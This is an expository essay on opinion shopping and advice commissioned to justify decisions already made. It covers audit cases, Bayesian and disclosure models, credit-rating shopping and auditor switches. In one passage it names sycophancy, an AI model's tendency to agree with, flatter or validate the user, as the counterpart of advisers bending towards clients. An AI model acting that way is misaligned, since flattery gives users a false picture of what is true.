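# Opinion shopping and advice commissioned to legitimize decisions already made

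## What opinion shopping and legitimating advice are

Opinion shopping means choosing among advisers, or among several answers to one question, by whether they favour what the person asking wants. It is best known from company audits, where it has worried regulators for decades, but people can do the same with lawyers, valuers, doctors or AI models. In a closely related practice, a person or organisation makes a decision and then obtains legitimating advice to justify it. With both practices, it is easy to confuse the question of whether the client's choice shaped the opinion that others saw with the question of whether that opinion was wrong.

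The parts of opinion shopping are easiest to see in audits. An outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are accurate and follow accepted accounting principles. The best result is an unqualified or "clean" opinion. The auditor can also qualify the opinion with stated exceptions, declare that the statements do not fairly present the company's position, or decline to give an opinion. Anything short of a clean opinion makes investors suspicious. Rietberg (1988) points out in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* that the company both picks and pays the auditor and can replace it at any time.

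In *The Accounting Profession*, a speech she gave as a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Peters (1985) described how one company used that freedom. Broadview Financial Corporation, which owned savings and loan businesses, had reported as revenue a $4 million fee connected with a sale of undeveloped land. Broadview had also lent the money for the purchase, and the fee came out of that loan, so the company was in effect counting its own money as income. It did not tell its auditors where the fee came from. When they found out, they told Broadview to restate its accounts. Broadview resisted and took the question to four other firms among the "Big Eight", then the largest accounting firms in the country. It stopped looking when it found a firm that would accept its treatment of the fee. Rietberg adds that Broadview later restated its reports without admitting or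 denying the SEC's allegations.

Broadview was the client, the person or organisation that seeks advice and chooses the adviser. The accounting firms were the advisers, and the investors and creditors who would read the accounts were the audience, the people the opinion is meant to persuade. The audience had no say in choosing the adviser, although the Supreme Court had held a year earlier, in a passage Peters quoted, that an auditor's "ultimate allegiance" is to creditors, stockholders and the investing public.

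### From the regulator's definition to a wider one

The SEC (1988) set out the usual meaning of opinion shopping when it adopted disclosure rules for companies that change auditors. The practice involves "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that would serve the company's reporting objectives, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". The company chooses its preferred treatment first and then looks for an auditor. Because the definition says only that the treatment "might" frustrate reliable reporting, a search that ends in accurate accounts can still count as opinion shopping. The same release warns of enforcement action if the practice results in false or misleading disclosures, which makes bad accounts a possible consequence of shopping rather than part of its definition. The SEC did infer from such a search that management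 may be trying to avoid an independent examination.

The definition of opinion shopping covers more than seeking a clean audit opinion. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, stress that a company may also shop for permission to use a particular accounting estimate. For example, if a company assumes that its machines will last twelve years instead of eight, it charges less depreciation each year and reports a higher profit, but the auditor's opinion may read the same as before.

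Opinion shopping can also happen outside accounting. Rietberg reports that accountants who defended consulting several firms compared it with getting additional legal interpretations, asset appraisals, engineering reports or actuarial valuations. Clients can shop for any of these. For example, a landowner might collect three valuations and show the bank only the highest. The wider definition that opened this section therefore omits the auditor and the clause about reliable reporting, and requires only that the client chose the adviser or the answer because it was favourable.

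Opinion shopping and legitimation often occur together, as they did at Broadview, which had already reported the fee when it looked for support. But either can occur without the other. The landowner may be shopping for an opinion without having decided anything yet. A minister who announces a policy and then asks the department's usual adviser for a supporting paper gets legitimating advice without shopping for it.

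### Four channels

A client's wishes can affect the advice that reaches an audience in four ways.

Selection means that the client picks an adviser or an answer because it is favourable. In Rietberg's invented example, a manufacturer has a promising technology that will cost a great deal for years before it earns anything, and the managers want to keep those costs out of the company's accounts. They set up a subsidiary, sell its stock to outside investors and advance it the research money in return for notes that the manufacturer can convert into stock. The manufacturer also dominates the subsidiary's board. The manufacturer's auditors say that the arrangement is form without substance and that the two sets of accounts should be combined, so it hires a second accounting firm that is willing to keep them separate. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off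 for troubled firms* (2019), an announcement of new research, also applies the term "opinion shopping" to a company that keeps its present auditor because that auditor is likely to be amenable.

Accommodation means that an adviser who has already been chosen shifts their opinion towards the client, knowingly or not. An auditor who fears losing the fee may bend the rules even for a client that never replaces its auditor. Rietberg notes that an auditor may feel pressure without any threat, simply because other firms would sign. In court, the tendency of experts' findings to lean towards the side that retained them is called adversarial allegiance. The corresponding term for AI models is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user.

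In framing the commission, the client sets the question, scope, data or timetable so that a favourable answer is likely. Accountants sometimes report on a hypothetical transaction that an intermediary describes to them without the facts of any particular company. SEC staff observed in a letter on such reports that the accountant knows only what the intermediary presents, which generally includes the effect the accounts are supposed to show. The accountant cannot find out whether another firm, with the full facts, has already reached a different conclusion. Broadview had tried something similar when it withheld the source of the $4 million from its first auditors.

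Suppression means the client withholds, delays or leaves in draft an opinion it does not like. A company might write to three accounting firms, hire the one that agrees and keep the other two replies private. The SEC considered making companies that changed auditors disclose which other accountants they had consulted and how far those accountants disagreed. It dropped the proposal, partly because commentators argued that the views of firms the company had not hired might be irrelevant. But the number of firms that disagreed seems relevant to an investor deciding how much weight to give the new auditor's opinion.

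Any of these channels can operate without the others, and selection does not require a dishonest adviser. Suppose five competent auditors look at a difficult question and two sincerely favour the client's treatment. A client who hires one of those two gets an honest opinion. Accounting standards leave room for such differences, and DeFond and colleagues accept that well-informed managers and auditors can disagree in good faith about an estimate. They add that a new auditor may let a questionable figure through simply because they know less about the business than the old one did. Their data cannot show whether an auditor went along with management or was fooled by it.

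Advisers are sometimes at fault for not knowing about an earlier objection. Peters mentions two savings and loan companies that changed auditors after a dispute over the accounting for mortgage-backed certificates. The new accountants never asked why their predecessors had objected, although professional standards required them to, and the SEC disciplined them.

Accommodation can happen even when the client has no choice of adviser. Suppose a regulator assigned auditors to companies by lot. An auditor might still hope to sell the company other services; according to Rietberg, audits had become a way for the large accounting firms to win lucrative consulting work in the 1980s. The auditor might also stay for many years and grow comfortable with the managers. The lottery would end selection but do little about either pressure. It also would not stop a company from asking an independent adviser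 a loaded question, or from withholding the answer where no rule required publication.

### What the terms leave out

Someone who asks for an ordinary second opinion wants to know whether the first was right. The SEC accepted that a company may have valid reasons to consult an accountant other than its own, and noted that some companies routinely do so on complex issues. Rietberg, however, holds that second opinions on the accounting for a transaction should not normally be encouraged. He rejects defenders' comparison of the practice to a patient seeing a second doctor, for two reasons. The patient wants a more accurate picture of an existing condition, whereas the shopper already knows what answer they want. And a medical opinion mainly concerns the patient, while an audit opinion serves outsiders who know less than the company does.

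Knowing the answer beforehand seems to be the stronger reason. A person can also shop for private comfort, making client and audience the same, and a company can sincerely consult a second firm even though outsiders will read the result. A practical test is how the client would respond to an unwelcome answer. Someone seeking a second opinion would weigh it with the first, while a shopper would ask someone else.

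Rietberg distinguishes opinion shopping from "auditor shopping", in which a client looks for cheaper or more competent service. Many clients change auditors only for those reasons.

Open advocacy also falls outside the terms, because its audience knows that the advocate is paid to take a side. A judge can weigh a barrister's arguments without treating the barrister's apparent conviction as a sign that the client is in the right. Readers of an audit, however, can't repeat it themselves, and they rely on the auditor's signature on the understanding that the auditor is independent. An advocate's brief is no longer open advocacy if the client presents it as an impartial study.

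A subordinate who tells a superior what the superior wants to hear is a more closely related case. Peters spoke about company accountants whose managers name a profit figure and expect the books to produce it. An accountant who complies is accommodating in the sense defined above. But the manager has not looked for a favourable adviser, and anyone who reads the figures as the company's own knows that an employee prepared them. The flattery becomes legitimating advice when the manager presents the subordinate's paper to the board as the reason for a decision made before the paper was written.

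### Three hard cases

A doctor forbids a patient all strenuous exercise after a minor heart complaint. The patient thinks the doctor is overcautious and finds another who permits running. The patient may well be right, but whether this was opinion shopping depends on what answers the patient would have accepted. It was a second opinion if the patient chose the new doctor for experience with athletes and would have accepted another refusal. If the patient meant to keep asking doctors until one said yes, it was opinion shopping, even if running turns out to be safe.

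A company that leaves an auditor who gives too many false alarms is a harder case, because outsiders have money at stake. The alarm is a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning of substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. DeFond and colleagues observe that clients' investors and creditors sue auditors almost exclusively when earnings were overstated, and rarely if ever when they were understated. Fear of being sued could plausibly also make an auditor too ready to warn. A sound company that receives such a warning may struggle to raise money, and switching to a better-calibrated auditor could make the published opinion more accurate.

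Under the SEC's wording, this company has not shopped unless its new accounts might frustrate reliable reporting, which fits the ordinary feeling that it has done nothing wrong. But nobody can apply the label without first judging which auditor's approach was more reliable, and that is usually the point in dispute. The wider definition depends on why the company chose the new auditor. The company shopped if it looked for a firm that would not warn, whatever its true condition, but not if it chose for accuracy by checking how often each firm's warnings had come true across many clients. These motives are hard to see. Rietberg concedes that companies can easily mask their reasons for changing auditors, and a failing company will complain of an overcautious auditor in the same words as a healthy one.

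In the last case, a board decides on good grounds to close a factory, then hires consultants to explain the decision to the staff. The decision is right and the consultants may believe what they write, but their report is legitimating advice because the board obtained it to justify a decision it had already made. Whether the report misleads anyone depends on how the board presents it. If the board labels it as the case for closure, the staff can treat it as advocacy and check its figures. If the board calls it an independent review that led to the closure, it asks the staff to treat the consultants' agreement as a further reason to think the decision right. Their agreement is no such reason if they would have written much the same report in support of a mistake.

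A shopped opinion can therefore be true, and so can a conclusion that someone paid to have confirmed, but such opinions are weaker evidence. An adviser's agreement is evidence for an audience to the extent that, had the client been wrong, the adviser would have disagreed and the audience would have heard about it. How much of that evidential value is lost when a client can keep asking depends on probabilities. An audience that knows or suspects how a client got its opinion may discount it, that is, give it less weight. Rietberg expects investors who have lost faith in audits to pay less for shares and creditors to charge more interest. If they cannot tell which companies shopped, some of that cost will fall on companies that obtained their clean opinions honestly.

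## What a favourable opinion proves when other opinions were sought

An approval is weaker evidence when the client can keep asking other advisers. For example, suppose a plan is as likely to be good as bad, and an honest adviser approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones.

Imagine 200 such plans, 100 good and 100 bad, each with one adviser. The advisers approve 80 of the good plans and 30 of the bad ones. Of the 110 approved plans 80 are good, so an approval raises the probability from 0.5 to 80/110, or 0.73. Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities:

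P(good, given approval) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

The top line is the chance that the plan is good and the adviser approves it. The bottom line adds the chance that the plan is bad and the adviser approves it anyway, giving the total chance of approval. If advisers approved good and bad plans equally often, an approval would be no evidence about the plan's quality, and the chance that the plan is good would stay at 0.5.

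### Five advisers and one visible approval

Now suppose the client asks five advisers, who judge the plan independently, and shows the audience one approval while hiding the other four replies. If the audience knows that the client asked five, it learns only that at least one of them said yes.

Each adviser refuses a bad plan with probability 0.7, so all five refuse it with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.17. The client therefore gets at least one approval for a bad plan 83% of the time. For a good plan the figure is above 99.9%. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, which gives 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.8319), or 0.55. The approval raises the audience's probability that the plan is good only from 0.50 to 0.55, although the adviser who signed it was as honest and competent as before.

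If each adviser approves with probability p and the client asks n of them, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to the example. Its last column shows what happens if the audience also learns that every other adviser refused.

| Advisers asked | Chance of at least one approval for a bad plan | Probability plan is good, other replies hidden | Probability plan is good, exactly one known to have approved |
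|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.51 | below 0.001 |

The last column falls quickly because refusals are much rarer for good plans. About 36% of bad plans get exactly one approval from five opinions, compared with only 0.6% of good plans.

Many clients would stop at the first approval, as Broadview did, rather than collect all five replies. If the audience learns that two advisers refused before a third approved, the probability is 0.18, the same as for any other order of one approval and two refusals. If it knows only that the client was prepared to ask up to five, the probability is again 0.55, because such a client gets an approval exactly when at least one of the five would give it. Stopping early saves fees but doesn't make the approval better evidence. With no limit on the number of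 advisers, a client can always get an approval eventually, so showing one proves nothing.

Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, applies the formula to litigants who hire several experts and call only the most helpful. In his example, the experts test soil for contamination. If a test wrongly reports contamination in 5% of clean samples, a plaintiff with a false claim who runs 15 tests has a 54% chance of at least one helpful result. If the test misses real contamination 25% of the time, a defendant who did pollute the soil has a 58% chance if he runs three tests. Gelbach concludes that this kind of search is likely to be cheaper for the side without the burden of proof. In his model, when the stakes are high enough, both sides keep hiring until an expert helps them, and the experts they call have "zero informational content".

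### Testing the premises

The case for distrusting the approval depends on three premises: the client hides the search, the advisers' errors are at least partly independent, and the client shows only approvals. If all three hold, the client could probably have obtained an approval for a bad plan too.

If the client discloses the search, the audience needs to know the advisers' replies as well as how many were asked, since the figure of 0.55 already assumes that the audience knows there were five. Disclosing the replies can help an honest client, because the most likely result for a good plan is four approvals out of five, which would raise the probability to 0.94. An audience that does not know whether any search took place has a harder problem, since it must also guess how often clients search.

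The independence of the advisers' errors matters just as much. Advisers who rely on the same faulty forecast will tend to make the same mistake, which makes shopping less effective but also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If all five always give the same answer, asking the other four gives the client no extra chance of an approval, so the one approval it shows still gives the full probability of 0.73. But five approvals would also give only 0.73, whereas five independent ones would give 0.99. If the advisers are equally likely to all give the same answer or to judge independently, one approval from a hidden search of five gives 0.61, and five open approvals give 0.79. Repeated answers from one AI model probably fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement.

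The premise that the client shows only approvals can be false even when the client consults many people. A client might ask five advisers and commit to publishing whichever reply arrives first. An approval published on those terms is worth 0.73, however many replies the client withholds, because the content of the replies did not affect which one the audience saw.

An approval can also be weak evidence when there was no search. Suppose the client already knows a lenient adviser who approves 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. That adviser's approval raises the probability that the plan is good only to 0.54, about as little as the hidden search of five does, and the client has no refusals to disclose. Robertson, a legal scholar replying to Gelbach, treats hiring multiple experts as only one mechanism of selection bias. Counting the advisers a client consulted will therefore miss some selection.

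### When each opinion costs money

In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study a client who pays for each test, sees the result in private and then decides whether to pay for another. Neither the client nor the audience knows whether the case is good, so each bad result makes the client more pessimistic about the next test. Because the client may give up after bad results, a favourable one gives the audience some evidence that the case is good. If tests are free, the client never gives up and cannot persuade anyone.

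In the running example, suppose an approval is worth $100,000 to the client whether or not the plan is good. The chance that the next adviser approves is 55% at the start, 41% after one refusal and 34% after two. It keeps falling with further refusals, but never below 30%, the chance that an adviser approves a bad plan.

- At $45,000 an opinion, the client asks once and gives up if refused, because a second attempt is worth only about $41,000. An approval raises the probability to 0.73.
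- At $35,000 it will ask a second adviser but not a third, and an approval raises the probability to 0.65.
- At $25,000 it never gives up, since even a hopeless plan has a 30% chance of winning $100,000 at each attempt. An approval leaves the probability at 0.50.

Few professional fees are likely to reach 30% of what the client stands to gain, so price alone will often fail to protect the audience. Felgenhauer and Schulte's remedy is for the audience to demand a larger number of favourable results. Suppose it insists on two approvals at $25,000 each. The client still finds it worthwhile to ask a first adviser. If that adviser refuses, finding two approvals would cost too much, and the client gives up. If the first adviser approves, the client keeps paying for opinions until it finds another approval. An audience that sees two approvals can therefore infer that the first adviser said yes,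 and the probability is back at 0.73. The second approval is not evidence by itself, since the client was bound to get it, but requiring it helps because clients whose first adviser refuses give up.

Even with this remedy, a client with cheap tests or high stakes may be unable to persuade an audience that can take in only a limited number of results, as when a journal restricts the length of articles. The same evidence is also less persuasive from a client with more to gain, so Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a large firm presenting identical findings.

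They also consider a researcher who is equally willing to publish either answer to a question, and who keeps testing until one side has enough support and then argues for it. Here strong incentives to publish do no harm, and low testing costs help by making the research worth doing. The problem in the earlier case arose because the client preferred one answer and so had reason to continue only after bad news.

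### When secrecy helps the audience

*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a biased sender whose audience cannot observe how much research the sender does. The sender discloses everything it finds, and does more research than it would if the audience were watching. This leaves the sender worse off, but the extra research can benefit society, so a rule requiring senders to disclose every test can do harm.

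Felgenhauer and Schulte explain why the sender in Henry's model hides nothing while the sender in theirs hides results. Henry's sender decides how much research to do before seeing any results, so the audience can work out the amount and treat any missing result as unfavourable. If a client instead decides after each reply whether to ask again, the audience cannot tell how many replies are missing. Shopping for opinions is usually closer to this second case, so the full disclosure in Henry's model seems optimistic here.

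When the search is hidden, the lack of an approval is also informative. In the running example, a single refusal lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.22. If a client is known to have asked five advisers and cannot produce any approval, the probability falls to 0.002. This may be valuable information for an audience that leans towards accepting, although a selected approval is little help to one that leans towards refusing.

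*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models an audience that is inclined to accept. A regulator will leave a drug on the market by default, and the manufacturer, whose safety standard is lower, can run more tests. If the regulator sees every result, the manufacturer may stop early, because weak evidence of harm could lead the regulator to withdraw a drug the company still wants to sell. If the company can test in private, it keeps testing and reveals the findings when they are bad enough that it wants the drug withdrawn too. Secrecy leaves both sides better off when their standards are far apart. When the standards are close, the company would have tested just as much in public, so secrecy only lets it hide results that the regulator would have acted on. The benefit also depends on the company wanting to withdraw a drug it knows to be unsafe, since a client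 who wants approval whatever the truth would never disclose bad results.

The sender may also be able to design the tests. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender choose the properties of each private test after seeing the earlier results. They find that the sender persuades less often than with public tests, but the audience gets better information. Decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise. Felgenhauer and Schulte, however, found that when the quality of the tests is fixed, higher stakes make a given set of results less convincing. Whether a client's eagerness should worry the audience therefore depends partly on whether the client can commission a more demanding test or only repeat the same one.

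### When the best of several beats one at random

Many opinions are numbers instead of a yes or no, and selecting among them can make the one the audience sees more informative. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare a single random observation with the highest of several, where each observation is the true value plus an error. Choosing the highest pushes the reported figure up, but they assume the audience knows how many observations there were, so it can subtract the expected exaggeration. How informative the figure is then depends on how widely the highest observation varies.

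Suppose a landowner collects three valuations and shows the bank the highest. If the valuers' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of $100,000, the highest valuation is too high by about $85,000 on average, but its spread is only about $75,000. By subtracting $85,000, the bank gets a more precise estimate than one valuation chosen at random would give it. The average of all three would be more precise still, with a spread of about $58,000.

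The result depends on how common very large overestimates are. When errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), large overestimates are rare, so the highest figures bunch together and reveal the true value ever more exactly as the pool grows without limit. Exponential errors produce large overestimates more often. The highest of three valuations then has a spread of about $117,000 and is a worse guide to the true value than a valuation picked at random. Di Tillio and colleagues show that for the Gumbel distribution, which lies between these two, selection shifts the figure without changing its spread, so the audience neither gains nor loses.

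In another version of the model, a biased researcher secretly chooses how much data to collect, at a cost. If collecting data is cheap enough and the errors follow a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution, an evaluator does better by asking for only the researcher's best result than by paying to examine a random sample of any size. The researcher collects a great deal of data in the hope of impressing the evaluator, who correctly anticipates this and adjusts for it.

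These gains come from seeing the highest of a fixed number of valuations, not the first to reach a target. Suppose the landowner needs a valuation of $2 million for a loan and keeps hiring valuers until one reaches it. The bank then sees a random draw from the part of the distribution above $2 million. Di Tillio and colleagues find that cutting off the lower part harms the audience when errors are normally distributed, even though showing the highest of a fixed number helps it. A client who stops at the first acceptable answer is usually selecting in this harmful way. A bank that mistakes the highest of three valuations for the only one will make no correction and will overvalue the land by $85,000 on average.

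## When an audience can see through selected advice

If a bank sees one valuation but knows the landowner has three, it can ask for the other two. A refusal suggests that neither is higher, because the landowner has little reason to hide a higher figure. Economists have shown that under certain conditions nobody can gain by hiding an unfavourable opinion. Credit ratings, audits and trials each fail to meet at least one of those conditions.

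### Why hiding should fail

Suppose an adviser scores a company's plan from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The company can publish the report for free or withhold it, but cannot alter it. Investors know that the report exists and pay more for a company with a higher expected score.

Suppose companies are scored from 1 to 5, and investors first assume that a silent company has the average score, 3. Companies that scored 4 or 5 will publish, since otherwise investors would take them for a 3. The companies still silent have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a company with a 3 does better by publishing. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s publish as well. Investors now take silence to mean a score of 1, so a company with a 1 gains nothing by hiding it.

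Economists call this unravelling. Grossman set out the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts found that a single biased source can be enough for unravelling to work, provided the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows both what the source wants and what information it could have produced.

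The argument changes the result in the earlier example of five advisers and one visible approval. The figure of 0.55 was calculated for a client that would show one approval however many it had. A client free to show every approval would do so, and an audience that knew about all five advisers could count each missing reply as a refusal. If the client then showed only one approval, the probability that the plan is good would be 0.02.

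### When nobody knows whether an opinion exists

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that the audience knows there is something to disclose. Suppose half of all plans are good and a client obtains an opinion with probability 0.6. The opinion reveals for certain whether the plan is good, and a client without one cannot prove that it has none.

Out of 100 clients, 60 obtain an opinion. For 30 of them it is favourable and they publish it, while the other 30 keep quiet. The 40 clients with no opinion are silent too, and 20 of those have good plans. The audience therefore sees 70 silent clients, of whom 20 have good plans:

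P(good, given silence) = 20 / 70 = 0.29

A naive audience, which learns nothing from silence, would put the chance that a silent client's plan is good at 0.5. A sceptical audience lowers it to 0.29 but has no reason to lower it to zero, so a client with an unfavourable opinion still gains by hiding it and passing as one that never asked. The 20 clients with good plans and no opinion lose out, because the audience cannot tell them from the other silent clients.

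The cost of publishing, such as the loss of trade secrets, can also stop the unravelling, as Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In the example with scores from 1 to 5, suppose each point is worth $10,000 to the company and publication costs it $12,000. Companies with a 5 publish first, followed by those with a 4. The silent companies then average 2, and a company with a 3 would gain only $10,000 by publishing, so it keeps quiet. Investors who understand the costs will therefore treat a silent company as a 2 rather than assume it scored a 1.

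Both models still assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, at least without repeated feedback.

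The senders therefore had good reason to hide bad news. The game was also an easy test of scepticism, since receivers knew that the sender had information to give. Readers of a published opinion often don't know whether another one exists, and they rarely get the repeated feedback that might teach them to ask.

### Shopping for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to default. Investors rely on the rating, but the bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency. An issuer can often get a preliminary, or indicative, rating before deciding whether to hire the agency. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes a former president of Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, who acknowledged "a lot of rating shopping" and said the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired.

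Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet until shortly before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 upgrades were more common than downgrades. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that shopping had begun to matter only recently because assets had grown more complex. They assume that each agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast, that the issuer can choose which forecast investors see, and that investors do not correct for the choice. The agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so an issuer gains little by choosing between them. As assets become more complex, the forecasts differ more and the most favorable one is further above the truth.

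If two agencies' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher forecast is too high by 0.56 of a standard deviation on average. Shopping therefore inflates the forecast even when neither agency has lowered its standards. It adds an average of 56 cents for a simple bond worth $100, with errors of about $1, and $5.60 for a complex security with errors of about $10.

#### Investors who take ratings at face value

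Bolton and colleagues add an agency that may lie. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and good ones never default. The agency receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality, and the issuer pays only if it likes the rating and wants it published. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors believe whatever rating they see. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a trusting investor might be a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the fund's investments perform.

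The agency is restrained by its reputation. If it gives a good rating after a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default half the time, and the agency has $10 million in future profits to lose. After a bad signal the chance of default is 40%, so an inflated rating costs the agency $4 million on average, and the agency will inflate for any fee above that. In a boom the default rate for bad investments might fall to 20%, and any fee above $1.6 million would then be enough. Booms may also bring in more trusting investors, which raises the fee an issuer can afford.

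Sophisticated investors ignore a rating they know the agency would have issued anyway. The issuer sells to trusting investors instead, at a price only they will pay. Bolton and colleagues find that when a single agency inflates its ratings in this way, the economy is worse off than it would be with no agency.

Two honest ratings contain more information than one, but a second agency also gives the issuer another chance at a favourable rating. If signals are right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a favourable rating from one honest agency and a 36% chance of at least one from two. When the two agencies disagree, their signals cancel out and the investment is as likely to be bad as good, but a trusting investor who sees only the favourable rating believes it is 80% likely to be good. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies produce worse investment decisions than one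 under a wide range of assumptions.

#### Investors who expect shopping

Shopping for ratings can do harm even when investors are not trusting. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, assume that every investor is rational and every agency truthful. The issuer starts out knowing no more than investors do. It can buy one rating, look at it, and then decide whether to buy another.

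If investors can see which agencies the issuer has paid, unravelling forces the issuer to publish every rating it bought. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a single published rating is the only one the issuer bought or the better of two. This is the same uncertainty as in Dye's model, but here it comes from the issuer's decisions about whether to seek another rating.

In one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's numerical examples, a project costs $1 million and pays $2 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The chance that it is good is 40%, and each rating is right 90% of the time. One high rating raises the chance to 86%, and two raise it to 98%. If one rating is high and the other low, the chance is 40% again and the project is worth only $800,000, so nobody should build it.

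If the issuer can hide any rating it likes, then in the model's equilibrium an issuer whose first rating is high buys a second one 68% of the time and publishes it only if it is also high. Investors who see a single high rating can work out from these figures that the chance of a good project is about 71%. They therefore pay $1.43 million instead of the $1.71 million the rating would be worth at face value, and on average this is the right price.

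But an issuer that is hiding a low rating can spend $1 million to build a project worth $800,000 and sell it for $1.43 million, so it builds the project. The investors' discount protects them on average but doesn't prevent the bad investment, and issuers with nothing to hide sell their projects for less than they are worth.

The discount also makes shopping more attractive. In the example, a second high rating would lift the price from $1.43 million to $1.96 million, a larger gain than if investors had taken the first rating at face value. An issuer would pay about $420,000 for the second rating, although its information is worth only about $43,000 in deciding whether to build. Most of the benefit goes to the agencies, which can charge more when investors cannot see who has consulted them. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that agencies would have reason to keep their dealings with issuers secret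 if they had the choice, while issuers would be better off if they could commit not to shop.

#### What bond data show

Corporate bonds give a fairly direct test. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how generously each agency tended to rate a given firm compared with the other agencies. A firm's new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that were generous to it, and the pattern was strongest among bonds with only one rating. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Both effects were larger for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's argument predicts.

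Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to be downgraded or to default, but investors demanded higher yields on them. Buyers of corporate bonds therefore seem to do at least some of the discounting that Sangiorgi and Spatt assume. They may be better at it than most audiences, since they have money at stake and can compare thousands of similar bonds.

Kronlund's test compares agencies' views of the same firm, which makes it stronger than a simple count of downgrades, because firms differ in ways that affect their ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) gives an example. Some companies take loans whose terms depend on their credit rating, either because they have good private information about their prospects or because they are too optimistic. Simply comparing downgrade rates between companies with and without these loans would therefore be misleading.

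The evidence on structured finance, in which banks bundle loans and sell the bundle in slices of differing risk, is more mixed. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite Benmelech and Dlugosz, who found that slices with only one rating were the most likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers were hiding other ratings. But they also cite Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, who found that collateralised debt obligations, a kind of structured product, defaulted more often when more agencies had rated them, even though investors had accepted lower yields on them. In that market, investors were apparently wrong to trust a security because it had several ratings.

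Rating agencies that resist opinion shopping may lose business. According to a 2007 press report cited by Sangiorgi and Spatt, the share of commercial mortgage deals that Moody's rated fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards. The drop is consistent with opinion shopping, although a single episode cannot rule out other causes.

### Reading a change of auditor

Investors can usually see that a company has replaced its auditor, so shopping for an audit opinion is harder to hide than shopping for an indicative rating. But investors still have to decide what the change means. Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, explains replacement by differences in what managers and auditors know. Managers may want to replace an auditor who has found out that a major customer is about to leave with one who does not know. They may also want a new auditor when they are sure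 that the company is sound but cannot convince the current one, who does not understand the business.

Investors see the same dismissal in both cases but should react in opposite ways. A company that dismissed its auditor for knowing too much is probably overvalued, while one whose auditor understood too little may be worth more than its accounts suggest. When neither company can prove its reason, investors can only apply an average discount, so the sound company is again undervalued because of the other.

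Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found support for the more innocent explanation. They studied US companies that switched between offices of the same accounting firm from 2000 to 2017. Some companies avoided going-concern opinions this way, but those that did tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and to choose offices with few false alarms. They also later reported higher-quality earnings than companies that tried and failed.

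An office may have few false alarms because it is accurate or because it is lenient and rarely warns anyone. The low bankruptcy risk and the better earnings figures make accuracy the more likely explanation. This may not hold for companies that leave their accounting firm altogether, since a new firm has its own reputation and starts with less knowledge of the client.

A client can also influence its auditor by threatening dismissal. Teoh (1992) examined such threats together with investors' reactions in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*. A threat is credible only if the client would gain by carrying it out, which depends partly on how investors would react. Suppose a going-concern opinion would reduce a company's value by $10 million, a new auditor has an even chance of giving a clean opinion, and changing auditors costs $1 million. If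 investors ignore the change, the company gains $4 million on average by dismissing its auditor. If they take $5 million off the value of any company that dismisses its auditor after a dispute, the company loses $1 million on average, and the auditor can ignore the threat.

Investors can impose a discount that large only if they know about the dispute, or if few companies change auditors for harmless reasons. When most changes are about fees, the discount will be small and the threat to change auditors will often be worth making. When a threat succeeds, the auditor gives way, keeps the client and signs a clean opinion. Investors then see no change to react to, and counting auditor changes will miss the cases in which pressure worked best.

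### When two sides select against each other

In a trial, each side has an opponent with a strong reason to present what that side leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to be sophisticated. For example, if two opponents can prove the same facts, one of them will always want to reveal whatever the other hides.

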